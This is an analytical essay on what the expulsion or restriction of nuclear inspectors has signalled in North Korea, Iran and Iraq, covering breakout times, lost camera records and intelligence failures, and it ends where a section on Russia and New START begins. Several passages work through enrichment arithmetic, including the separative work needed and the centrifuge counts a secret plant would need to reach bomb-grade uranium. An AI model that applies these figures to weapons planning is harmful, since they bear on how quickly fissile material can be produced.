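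Diplomacy moved more slowly than officials expected. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said on 8 January that he would wait "weeks and not months" before going back to the Board. The Board was due to meet in late January but postponed the meeting, reportedly because South Korea asked for time to send an envoy. The envoy went to Pyongyang but did not meet the country's leader, Kim Jong Il. Russia still opposed a referral on 4 February, saying that "internationalising" the question would be counterproductive. When the Security Council expressed its concern on 9 April, the plant would have been about halfway through the rods if it had worked at a steady pace.

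The United States, meanwhile, opposed the kind of bargain that had ended the crisis of 1994. Its officials were willing to discuss how North Korea would meet its obligations, but not to offer anything in return. Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, said the government did not intend "to pay for this horse again". On 28 December the United States announced a policy of "tailored containment", which combined diplomatic and economic pressure, perhaps including the interception of missile exports, with the prospect of aid if North Korea reversed course. Sanctions were a possible next step. North Korea's ambassador to the UN said his government would treat them as a declaration of war, and John Bolton, the American under secretary for arms control, said in late January that the United States did not want them in the near term.

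The remaining option was force. According to Sanger and Schmitt, Pentagon officials believed that a precise strike on the reprocessing plant, which stood above ground and away from towns, could set the programme back by years. But American officials feared that North Korea would retaliate against South Korea or Tokyo, causing enormous casualties. A strike would also have missed the enrichment programme, because nobody in Washington knew where it was. Roh Moo-hyun, South Korea's president-elect, said publicly that he would oppose an attack. The American commander in the Pacific asked for about 2,000 more troops and for two dozen bombers to go to Guam, according to CBS News' *Korean Plant Puzzles Nuke Experts*, but the defence secretary had not approved the request when the story appeared.

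The Bush administration's preparations for war in Iraq also drew attention away from North Korea, and some administration officials did not want to distract other governments from the war. For several weeks the administration said nothing in public about the trucks at the pond, and it had not yet shared the photographs widely with its allies. ElBaradei said at the time that Iraq was years behind North Korea in nuclear ability.

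Inspectors were present in 1994, when Washington took the threat seriously enough to plan a strike. They were also present in late December 2002, when North Korea cut the seals, but their reports did not produce as strong a response, so their presence alone does not explain the difference. In 1994 the United States combined a threat with an offer, and the fuel was still too hot to use. By 2003 the fuel was ready, and Washington made neither a clear threat nor an offer. Inspectors mattered most after the 1994 bargain, because they could confirm year after year that the rods were still in the pond.

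Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, defends the system on different grounds. The treaty and the IAEA could not by themselves keep North Korea from leaving or from building weapons, but they exposed its violations with credible evidence, which gave other governments a legitimate basis for a response. The record up to 2003 supports this argument about detection, but the response was slow. The Council expressed concern 99 days after the inspectors left, and did not impose sanctions until five days after the first nuclear test.

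### A bargaining move as well as a breakout

Many observers thought that North Korea had expelled the inspectors to negotiate. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, described the expulsion and the withdrawal as a repeat of 1993 and 1994, when similar threats had won the country energy supplies. North Korea's own statements fit this reading. In December it said that any new freeze of its plants depended on the attitude of the United States. In early January its ambassador in Beijing said that a non-aggression treaty would easily settle the matter. Even in its statement of withdrawal, North Korea denied any intention of making nuclear weapons and suggested that the United States could verify this separately.

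North Korea also did the work openly. Kurt Campbell, a former Pentagon adviser, told CBS News that moving the cargo "in broad daylight" looked like brinkmanship, though he still thought it extremely serious. Kim Dong-kyu, an analyst in Seoul, went further and called the trucks a "Potemkin village", a show for the satellites, according to Fox News. Another analyst in Seoul expected North Korea to keep reprocessing in reserve.

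Hecker's visit to the empty pond was strong evidence that the trucks were not only for show. North Korea could still have been bargaining, since a government can produce plutonium and offer to stop in exchange for concessions. In December 2003 North Korea proposed a new freeze. A month later, Kim Gye Gwan told Hecker that the delay had not helped the Americans, since the arsenal could grow in the meantime. Sanger and Schmitt reported that by the end of January 2003, a growing number of officials in Washington already believed North Korea was making bombs as fast as it could and perhaps hoped to use them as leverage.

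Kim Gye Gwan also claimed that the plutonium was at first for peaceful use, and that his government changed its purpose only as American hostility grew. The account is self-serving, and the speed of the reprocessing makes it hard to believe. But if there is any truth in it, the government had not yet decided to change the plutonium's purpose in December 2002, so no inspector or satellite could have detected that decision then.

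When North Korea unsealed its reprocessing plant, there was little doubt that it would produce plutonium, but it was unclear whether it would trade the plutonium away. Some American officials argued for staying calm and offering nothing, which was sensible if Kim Jong Il was staging a crisis to win concessions. But if he was building an arsenal, staying calm gave him the months he needed.

### What was left to warn of in 2009?

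Inspectors returned to Nyongbyon in July 2007, after North Korea had agreed in the six-party talks to shut the site down. They confirmed that five facilities had stopped operating, then sealed them. In September 2008 North Korea barred them from the reprocessing plant. On 5 April 2009 it launched a rocket that used missile technology. The Security Council condemned the launch, and North Korea responded by expelling the inspectors.

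The second expulsion took two days in April 2009. North Korea told the inspectors on 14 April that it was ending all cooperation. They removed their seals and switched off their cameras on 15 April and left on 16 April, according to the IAEA. North Korea also said it would restart all its plants and reprocess its spent fuel, and its officials threatened another nuclear test, as the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2010) records. North Korea carried out the test on 25 May, 39 days after the inspectors left.

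Those 39 days were probably too short to be a breakout, because reprocessing the rods in 2003 had taken more than five months. The device tested in May 2009 almost certainly contained plutonium from before the expulsion. North Korea had already tested a bomb in 2006, and *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (Niksch, 2009) reports that by May 2009 the country had apparently produced enough plutonium for five to eight weapons since 2003. The inspectors had been watching a closed reactor and had no access to the places where North Korea kept its plutonium or built its weapons, so they could have stayed through April and May without learning anything about the test.

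The 2009 expulsion came years too late to warn of a first bomb. Even the 2002 expulsion may have come too late, since the CIA thought that North Korea might already have one or two weapons. Outsiders could still hope to prevent a larger arsenal. In 2003, Squassoni suggested that the important threshold might lie between one or two bombs, enough to demonstrate a capability, and the 10 to 20 that would make a modest deterrent.

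On this narrower question, the warning of April 2009 was early and quite clear. North Korea said that it would reprocess the last load of fuel from its reactor, and in November 2009 it announced that it had done so and had begun to turn the plutonium into weapons, according to Nikitin (2011). Other governments had about seven months to respond, but there was little they could usefully do. The Security Council had already condemned the rocket launch, and its next resolution and sanctions came after the May nuclear test, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010). A strike would have carried the same risks as in 2003, but against a country that had since tested two bombs. Hecker estimated in 2010 that North Korea had between 24 and 42 kg of plutonium in all, enough for four to eight simple weapons.

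### The centrifuge hall

The more important consequence of the 2009 expulsion was a uranium enrichment plant that came to light a year and a half later. On 12 November 2010 North Korean officials showed Hecker and two colleagues from Stanford University two long halls full of centrifuges, seen from an observation deck in a building about 100 metres long at the Nyongbyon fuel factory. After persistent questioning, the chief engineer said there were 2,000 centrifuges, enriching uranium to an average of 3.5 per cent for a new power reactor. Hecker had expected to see a "couple of dozen", according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*.

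He had first visited the building in February 2008, when it still housed machinery for making metal fuel rods, to check that North Korea had disabled the machinery. The building was part of the fuel factory that IAEA inspectors had found shut down in the summer of 2007. His hosts now told him that they had begun construction in April 2009, the month the inspectors left, and had finished a few days before this visit.

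That would be about 19 months, whereas Iran had needed around 20 years to buy, build and run centrifuge cascades of comparable size. North Korea had very likely developed the machines for years at places no inspector had visited, then installed them in the empty building. In 2004 its officials had told Hecker that they had no enrichment equipment and no specialists in the field. If the work was already under way, it was a sneak-out carried out while the inspectors lived at Nyongbyon, and their departure only allowed North Korea to move it to the site.

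Satellite images had revealed the construction site of the new reactor, a pit about 40 by 50 metres and 7 metres deep, before Hecker saw it from the ground. They were little help in finding the centrifuges. They showed the building's new blue roof, but workers had completely rebuilt the interior, and from above a hall with 2,000 centrifuges looks much like any other factory. Nobody outside North Korea had identified it, although it stood in the middle of the country's most closely watched nuclear site.

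North Korea had given some warning. In April 2009 it announced that it would build its own reactor and make the fuel for it, and that September it told the Security Council that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. Hecker's hosts told him, "No one believed us, including you, Dr. Hecker." Outsiders had doubted similar claims about the plutonium in 2003. After two decades of North Korean bluffs and denials, governments had reason to discount its claims, and without inspectors they could not quickly check them.

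Hecker calculated that the plant could make up to 2 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year. If the engineers rearranged the cascades, it could instead make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium, somewhat more than one bomb's worth by the IAEA's measure. A person or instruments on site could easily have detected which it was making. He was more worried that North Korea might have another hall of the same size or larger elsewhere, already set up to make bomb material. Since nobody had found the one at Nyongbyon, he saw little prospect of finding a second.

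North Korea's decision to show the centrifuge hall revived the old argument about its motives. Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea’s Mixed Messages* (2010) cited the new three-storey guest house at the site and argued that anyone who puts a plant at Nyongbyon intends to show it. Nikitin reports that some analysts saw an attempt to draw other governments back into negotiations, while others saw proof that North Korea would press on despite the sanctions. Late in 2010 North Korea reportedly offered to let international inspectors return and discussed shipping out 12,000 unused fuel rods. Hecker reports that the unused fuel in storage was enough to load the old plutonium reactor once more. It was now harder to replace, because North Korea had turned the building where it made such rods into the centrifuge hall.

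## What has Iran's removal of monitoring since 2021 signalled?

Iran has ended inspectors' access in stages since February 2021, whereas North Korea expelled them within three weeks of announcing that it would restart its nuclear plants. In September 2026 Iran still admitted inspectors to its power station at Bushehr. For the first four years, Iran was also building up a stock of uranium close to weapons grade, and inspectors kept measuring it. They last visited an enrichment plant on 11 June 2025, two days before Israel attacked, and Iran shut them out of its enrichment plants only after the attack.

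Iran first removed the monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, officially the JCPOA. The deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kg in gas form, which kept its breakout time at a year or more. Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, later explained that a year would give other governments time to organise a response, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments one by one.

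For each loss of monitoring, the table shows Iran's uranium stock, its breakout time and US intelligence's public assessment. The stock figures up to 2023 are from the IAEA's quarterly reports closest to each date. The breakout estimates are from American officials, including Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, for the 2021 estimate.

| Step | Most enriched uranium | Breakout estimate | US intelligence on a weapon |
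|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021: extra monitoring ends | 17.6 kg at 20% | Months | Programme halted in 2003, not resumed |
| June 2021: camera data lost at Karaj | 2.4 kg at 60% | A few months at best | No change |
| June 2022: 27 cameras removed | 43.1 kg at 60% | As little as one week (March 2022) | No change |
| September 2023: inspectors barred | 121.6 kg at 60% | 10–15 days (March 2023) | No change |
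| June 2025: strikes, then suspension | 440.9 kg at 60% | Probably less than one week (May 2025) | Not building a weapon |
| February 2026: second war | 440.9 kg, unverified since June 2025 | No public figure; up to a year for a finished weapon | Iran meant to rebuild; no public judgement on weapons work |
| November 2026: IAEA Board meets | The same 440.9 kg, still unverified | Unclear | No newer public judgement |

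The estimated breakout time was a few days longer in 2023 than in 2022, although it should have fallen because the stock had nearly tripled. The officials probably made different assumptions, and a difference this small means little.

The fall from a year to about a week is so large because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, when centrifuges have to process a great deal of natural uranium to separate out the 0.7 per cent that is uranium-235. Making 1 kg of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Starting from 60 per cent uranium, it takes about 2 units if the waste contains 20 per cent. Centrifuges that needed a year to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium would therefore need little more than four days from the 60 per cent stock,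 plus the time needed to rearrange them.

### Recordings held back

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional protocol and the other monitoring measures specific to the deal. Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear facilities under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, but they could no longer go to undeclared places at short notice or enter the workshops where Iran made centrifuges. Iran also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear plants, although the IAEA regards giving this notice as a legal duty that no state can drop on its own.

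The cameras in the workshops kept running under a temporary arrangement, described in the IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022). The agency's staff serviced them every three months, and the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. According to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, Iran would hand the recordings over if the United States lifted its economic sanctions as part of a return to the deal. The inspectors could then reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made.

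Iran filmed its centrifuges and kept the recordings for the inspectors, which makes more sense as a bargaining position than as an attempt to hide them. The Iran Primer describes the February 2021 cut in monitoring as retaliation for the killing of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020, reportedly by Israel. Within days of the killing, Iran's parliament had ordered the cut unless other governments eased sanctions within about two months. Those governments therefore knew in advance when the cut would come and what would prevent it.

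The bargaining had some success. Western governments planned a resolution against Iran at the IAEA Board in September 2021 but dropped it after Iran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*.

Meanwhile, Iran was gaining experience with better centrifuges, and no later agreement could take that experience away. American officials concluded in 2021 that even a restored deal could not bring back the twelve-month breakout time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Officials*. Inspectors could see Iran's progress without the withheld recordings because they could watch the enrichment plants directly.

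### The gap at Karaj

In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj, near Tehran, damaged some of the IAEA's cameras and destroyed data. Iran blamed Israeli sabotage. The workshop made rotor tubes, which are the fast-spinning cylinders inside a centrifuge, and bellows, which are the flexible joints between sections of the tube. Iran did not let the agency install new cameras there until December, and the agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

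The IAEA judged that it could never fully rebuild the record of rotor and bellows production since February, but it hoped to check whether Iran's future declarations were plausible by comparing them with the surviving recordings. Iran also allowed cameras in two new workshops, at Isfahan and Natanz, so for a few months the agency was filming more places than before. An accident or an attack by a third party had caused the first gap, and Iran's delay had lengthened it.

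### Twenty-seven cameras

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA Board censured Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at three undeclared sites. The traces dated from a secret programme before 2003. Thirty members voted for the resolution, two voted against, and three abstained. *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* (Gambrell, 2022) reports that on the same day Iran shut down two monitoring devices at Natanz and told the agency in a letter that it would remove the equipment installed for the deal. Iran began removing 27 cameras the next day. About 40 others stayed because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement required them.

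Most of the 27 cameras had monitored places where Iran made, assembled or tested centrifuges without any uranium in them. Iran also removed an instrument that continuously measured enrichment at Natanz and a flow meter at its heavy water plant. Heavy water is used in a type of reactor well suited to making plutonium.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the agency had three to four weeks before the damage became permanent. At a press conference, he explained that the agency knew the workshops' capacity, so it could make a useful estimate of their output over a short gap but not a long one. After a long gap, any new deal would lack a baseline, because nobody could limit Iran's centrifuges without knowing how many it had. He said that missing the deadline would be a "fatal blow" to reviving the deal.

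The deadline passed without the cameras being reinstalled. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that with the cameras gone, the agency lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's centrifuges, rotors and bellows, its heavy water and its uranium ore concentrate, the refined ore from which enrichment starts. The agency does not expect to restore any of it.

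Grossi said that Iran was within weeks of having enough material for a bomb. Three days later, a reporter asked him whether the removal of monitoring had changed how close Iran was. He answered that nothing had happened since to alter his estimate, and that the only change was that the agency could see less of the programme. A few days later he told CNN that he might no longer be able to confirm that the programme was peaceful, according to The Iran Primer (2022). He also said he could not see what Iran hoped to gain, because it needed other countries' trust to revive its economy.

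Iran's foreign ministry called the censure "political, wrongful and unconstructive" and held its sponsors, the United States, Britain, France and Germany, responsible for the consequences. The timing supports retaliation as a motive, since Iran acted within hours of the vote. But Iran also planned two more groups of advanced centrifuges at Natanz that week. Retaliation may explain why Iran acted that day, but the government could also have welcomed the loss of records.

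### Fewer experts, the same plants

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said they made up about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. Iran said it was responding to American and European pressure at the agency's Board. In August 2025 it barred two more inspectors because they had taken some pages describing the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna after a visit in May. The IAEA, which had returned the pages within two weeks, called their removal an oversight and considered the ban unjustified.

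Neither decision hid any building or uranium. The number of approved inspectors is a poor guide to what inspectors can see. In September 2025 the agency still had 122 approved inspectors for Iran, but almost none of the country's nuclear sites were open to them.

Until June 2025, inspectors could still see a good deal of Iran's enrichment programme. Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges at three declared enrichment plants, two at Natanz and one under a mountain at Fordow. Grossi visited both sites in November 2024 and described the plants as under regular inspection (IAEA (2024)). Inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and at the smaller Natanz plant on 11 June. They had verified 432.9 kg, or 98 per cent, of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that the agency estimated Iran had on 13 June.

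The inspectors could also tell how quickly the stock was growing. It rose by 32.3 kg in the four weeks before the attack. At that rate, Iran was adding a bomb's worth, about 42 kg by the IAEA's measure, every five weeks. The inspectors could see large changes at the declared plants, but not the workshops or any research on bomb design, which Iran had not let them check since February 2021.

That left it mainly to intelligence agencies to judge whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. For years, American analysts had judged that Iran stopped its weapons programme in 2003 and had not resumed it. In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence dropped its usual statement that Iran was not carrying out the key work needed for a testable device. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* says that by March of that year American and Israeli sources had reportedly found new computer modelling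 and experiments that could shorten the route to a crude bomb. US analysts waited for more conclusive signs of weapons work, while Israeli intelligence favoured early warning and preventive action.

In 2025 the United States still publicly judged that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader had not reversed the 2003 decision. Grossi later said that in June 2025 the IAEA had no information pointing to a systematic programme to build one.

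### The attack came before the suspension

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had cooperated poorly since 2019 over undeclared material and sites. Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and more advanced centrifuges for Fordow. It did not cut access, and it agreed to the agency's request to inspect the new plant the next day.

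Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the agency cancelled the visit. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on three nuclear sites. With Iran's agreement, the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, 19 days after the first attack, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

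The IAEA itself decided to withdraw its inspectors, because of the bombing. Other governments can therefore infer Iran's intentions only from its later suspension of cooperation, which the IAEA called "deeply regrettable". Without the dates, the events could be mistaken for a typical breakout, since Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for ten bombs, the inspectors left, and a law kept them out.

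The agency also lost track of the uranium after the attack. On 13 June Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any uranium it moved. Iran has declared nothing since, so other governments do not know whether it moved the stock before the bombing, after it or not at all. Araghchi said in March 2026 that the uranium was under the rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The IAEA thinks it is still in the country. Western governments also believe most of it survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

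The records lost in 2022 became more important after the strikes wrecked Iran's known plants. A few hundred missing centrifuges had been a secondary worry while those plants were running under inspection, but afterwards any spare machines might have been the quickest way back to a bomb.

A secret plant would not need many centrifuges. On the assumptions used above, turning 60 per cent uranium into one bomb's worth of 90 per cent uranium takes about 62 separative work units. If an advanced centrifuge does 5 units a year, 150 of them could finish in a month, and the 180 unaccounted-for machines in the earlier workshop example would need 25 days. These figures leave out the time to build and test the plant, and there is no public evidence that Iran has one. Still, gaps in tracking uranium and centrifuges are much worse together, because without the missing uranium, the same 180 machines would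 need about six years to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium.

### A partial return

Iran let inspectors return to some sites. They went back to Bushehr in late August 2025, and on 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume the other inspections. After UN sanctions came back into force later that month, the agency still carried out ten inspections in October and November, three at Bushehr and seven at undamaged facilities in Tehran. Grossi told the Board on 19 November that inspectors were back at many of the sites unaffected by the attacks (IAEA (2025)).

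On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking Grossi to report regularly on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. It still admitted inspectors to undamaged sites, and by late February 2026 they had visited all of these except a power station in the early stages of construction. Iran kept the bombed sites closed and gave the agency no written account of them or of the uranium they had held.

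Satellite images partly replaced on-site monitoring, as they had in North Korea. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that images showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing. It also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not determine its purpose without a visit.

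Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran on 17 and 26 February, and the two sides had planned technical discussions in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the inspectors stopped work for a second time. Most targets were conventional military ones, but the attacks also damaged the entrance buildings of the larger Natanz plant and, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), severely damaged the heavy water plant.

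This second interruption ended the access the agency had regained. Between the start of the war and November 2026, its inspectors went only to Bushehr, in June and again in September. In late 2025 they could confirm that nobody was separating plutonium at two sites in Tehran, the research reactor and a plant for medical isotopes, but by June 2026 they could no longer confirm this.

The effect of the attacks is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* records that the 2025 US National Security Strategy said the June strikes had "significantly degraded" the nuclear programme, while the 2026 National Defense Strategy said "obliterated". US intelligence estimated in the summer of 2025 that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reported that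 this estimate had not changed two months into the second war. US and Iranian officials have both said that Iran has not resumed enrichment, but inspectors have not been able to check.

### Stonewalling or self-protection

When the Board met in November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of a "stonewalling strategy". They pointed out that Grossi saw no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed sites and that his inspectors had long been ready. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group that follows the programme, had also attributed the near-total loss of monitoring to Iran's suspension of access.

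Iran blames the attacks, and its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November 2025 that the agency's own report traced the situation to them (*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, 2025). A year later he said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says it is firmly committed to resuming full inspections once conditions allow, but will not discuss them while President Trump threatens its nuclear sites.

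More specifically, Iran argued in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that it had no solid guarantee that inspection results "would not be used for further attacks". The United States sits on the IAEA Board and receives the agency's reports. Iran also cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

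This fear is reasonable, because an inspector who found the uranium in a particular tunnel would be reporting the location of the most valuable target in Iran. The fear may also explain why Iran opened its undamaged sites in late 2025 but not the bombed ones. Other governments already knew what was at the undamaged sites, but a visit to Fordow or Isfahan would have shown an attacker what the bombs had missed.

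A government saving the uranium for a weapon would also refuse inspections and cite the risk of attack, so Iran's refusal does little to show which explanation is right. The agency has looked for requests that would be easier to grant. Ten days before the second war, it offered to examine the plans of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran. In November 2026 it suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's security argument would look weaker if it refused even steps that would reveal nothing to an attacker. But almost any information about the uranium could help an attacker, and a written declaration would have to say where it is.

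Iran's account is hardest to defend in the case of the Isfahan enrichment plant. Iran has never told the agency exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex, but a senior diplomat said its location and condition were still unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says the plant was attacked in June 2025. However, Iran had agreed to open it on the morning the bombing began, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep it secret from the start.

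### What the steps warned of

Iran's cuts to monitoring in 2021, 2022 and 2023 were false alarms for breakout at its declared plants. Inspectors saw no breakout there in the more than four years between the first cut and the Israeli attack. Secret production elsewhere, known as a sneak-out, is harder to rule out because centrifuge records are missing. But according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran was secretly making bomb material.

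If Iran had meant to break out, its first cut to monitoring might have given governments just enough warning. Blinken then estimated that breakout would take months, and governments that needed 30 days to decide and 60 to act would have had little or no time to spare. By June 2022 the breakout time had fallen to about a week, far too short for such a response even if Iran had started only on the day it removed the cameras.

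The monitoring that Iran left in place gave better warning in those years than its removal of the rest. Reports from the remaining inspectors showed enrichment rising from 20 to 60 per cent and the stock growing towards ten bombs' worth. This evidence was timely and fairly clear about Iran's growing capability, but it did not reveal a decision to build a weapon, and perhaps Iran had not made one. Wohlstetter had warned of this situation in 1976, saying that a state could collect the material first and decide later whether to build a weapon.

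Governments acted unevenly on what they knew. They dropped the rebuke in September 2021, which preserved some recordings, at least for a while. Iran responded to the censure of June 2022 by removing 27 of the agency's cameras, and nobody reached a deal within Grossi's deadline. The only forceful response, the Israeli and American attack of June 2025, did not follow an expulsion. It came while inspectors could still say how much uranium Iran had. The attack set back a programme that could have made a bomb's worth of material in under a week, but it left the location of 440.9 kg of 60 per cent enriched uranium unknown.

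Diplomatic pressure over the suspension itself came slowly. The Board referred the case to the Security Council only in September 2026, about 14 months after Iran's law. It had referred North Korea 62 days after the country announced the restart. The Council met on 27 October, but China and Russia can veto any new sanctions, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called the referral largely symbolic. By the Board's next meeting in November, talks between Washington and Tehran had stalled, and there was speculation about another round of strikes.

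## How often is the end of access followed by a weapon?

North Korea started making plutonium within weeks of expelling inspectors in 2002, while Iran's cuts to monitoring from 2021 to 2023 led to no known breakout. In a wider comparison that includes Iraq in 1998, Iran in 2006 and Russia in 2022, states ended access in six cases, and weapons work was under way in only two, both in North Korea. Governments also ran at least five secret programmes while inspectors were still visiting their countries. The most damaging false alarm was over Iraq, where the inspectors' absence helped persuade American intelligence agencies that a nuclear programme had restarted.

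### Iraq without inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the rest. In January 1998 Iraq stopped a team led by the American inspector Scott Ritter from working and called him a spy, a charge the Americans rejected, according to Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998). The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad to settle the dispute. On 23 February Iraq promised the inspectors "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access".

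Iraq kept to the agreement for less than six months. On 5 August it halted cooperation with UNSCOM and the IAEA and refused to resume until the Security Council agreed to lift the embargo on Iraqi oil, according to a White House chronology. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head, had been in Baghdad until the day before. In *Report by the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission*, Butler (1998) still thought his inspectors could finish disarming Iraq soon if it disclosed everything and cooperated honestly. In September the Council suspended its regular sanctions reviews until Iraq reversed its decision, according to the Acronym Institute. Iraq ended all remaining cooperation in October.

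The UN, not Iraq, pulled the inspectors out that December, on the eve of an American and British bombing campaign, according to the BBC's *Iraqi Non-Cooperation*. Iraq then vowed not to let them back. Iraq had openly stated its conditions for cooperating, and the inspectors left because the bombing was about to start. Neither event was a sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

The IAEA continued to visit once a year to check Iraq's declared uranium, most recently in January 2002. These visits could show whether Iraq had diverted that uranium, but not whether it was building centrifuges elsewhere.

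### How absence became evidence

American intelligence agencies had long expected Iraq to take advantage of any break in inspections. In 1993 most of them predicted that Iraq would "rapidly accelerate" its nuclear work if sanctions ended, and especially if inspections did. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which the US president appointed to investigate the intelligence failure, traces much of this expectation to 1991, when the agencies discovered after the Gulf War that Iraq had been far closer to a bomb than they had thought. They did not want to underestimate it again.

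At first, US intelligence agencies were cautious about drawing conclusions from the inspectors' absence. In 1999 a joint committee of the agencies noted that Iraq had more opportunity for secret work, but that there was no specific evidence of any. In December 2000, after two years without inspections, the agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme.

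In March 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for small artillery rockets. The inspectors' old records supported the rocket explanation, because in 1996 Iraq had declared rockets that used tubes of the same size and material.

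The CIA's view prevailed in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment for policymakers. Most agencies concluded with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002), most also thought that the work had started "about the time that UNSCOM inspectors departed", in December 1998. Yet they had found no firm evidence of it from the two years after the inspectors left. They inferred the restart later from the tubes and other purchases, and dated it to when Iraq had the opportunity. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented and refused to "speculate" that a programme had begun soon after the departure.

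The inspectors' departure also left the agencies with much less information. A Senate investigation found that they had relied too heavily on UN inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. After 1998 the CIA had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons, as the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* noted. Analysts relied instead on defectors and foreign intelligence services, some of whose reports were false. They also based new assessments on old ones without repeating the earlier doubts.

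The WMD Commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq, which had hidden weapons programmes before, but it criticised them for letting the suspicion harden until they needed proof that Iraq did *not* have prohibited weapons. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely "cover story". The CIA also attributed its shortage of evidence partly to Iraq's skill at concealment, so a lack of evidence could not count in Iraq's favour.

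The agencies had estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb. Even if it had started in December 1998, it would not have finished before the end of 2003, which left time for inspectors to check. They returned in autumn 2002, and the IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The CIA did not change its assessment, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

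The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had not worked on nuclear weapons design since 1991. Its head, Charles Duelfer, said in 2004 that there was "no evidence" that the nuclear programme had ever restarted, according to RFE/RL. Iraq's ability to rebuild it had declined, partly because the weak economy drove scientists abroad.

Suspicions about what Saddam Hussein wanted were better founded. The group found that he hoped to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended, and that he raised salaries at Iraq's atomic energy commission in the late 1990s. Iraq also bought more for its missile programmes after the inspectors left and deployed missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit. It was therefore reasonable to treat the end of access as a warning about missiles, although it was a false alarm about nuclear weapons.

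### Russia and the warhead limit

Russia already had a large nuclear arsenal when it ended American inspections, so breakout in its case would have meant exceeding the limits of the New START treaty. The treaty, in force from 2011, limited Russia and the United States each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. In one type of inspection, the host declared how many warheads were on each missile at a base, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads.

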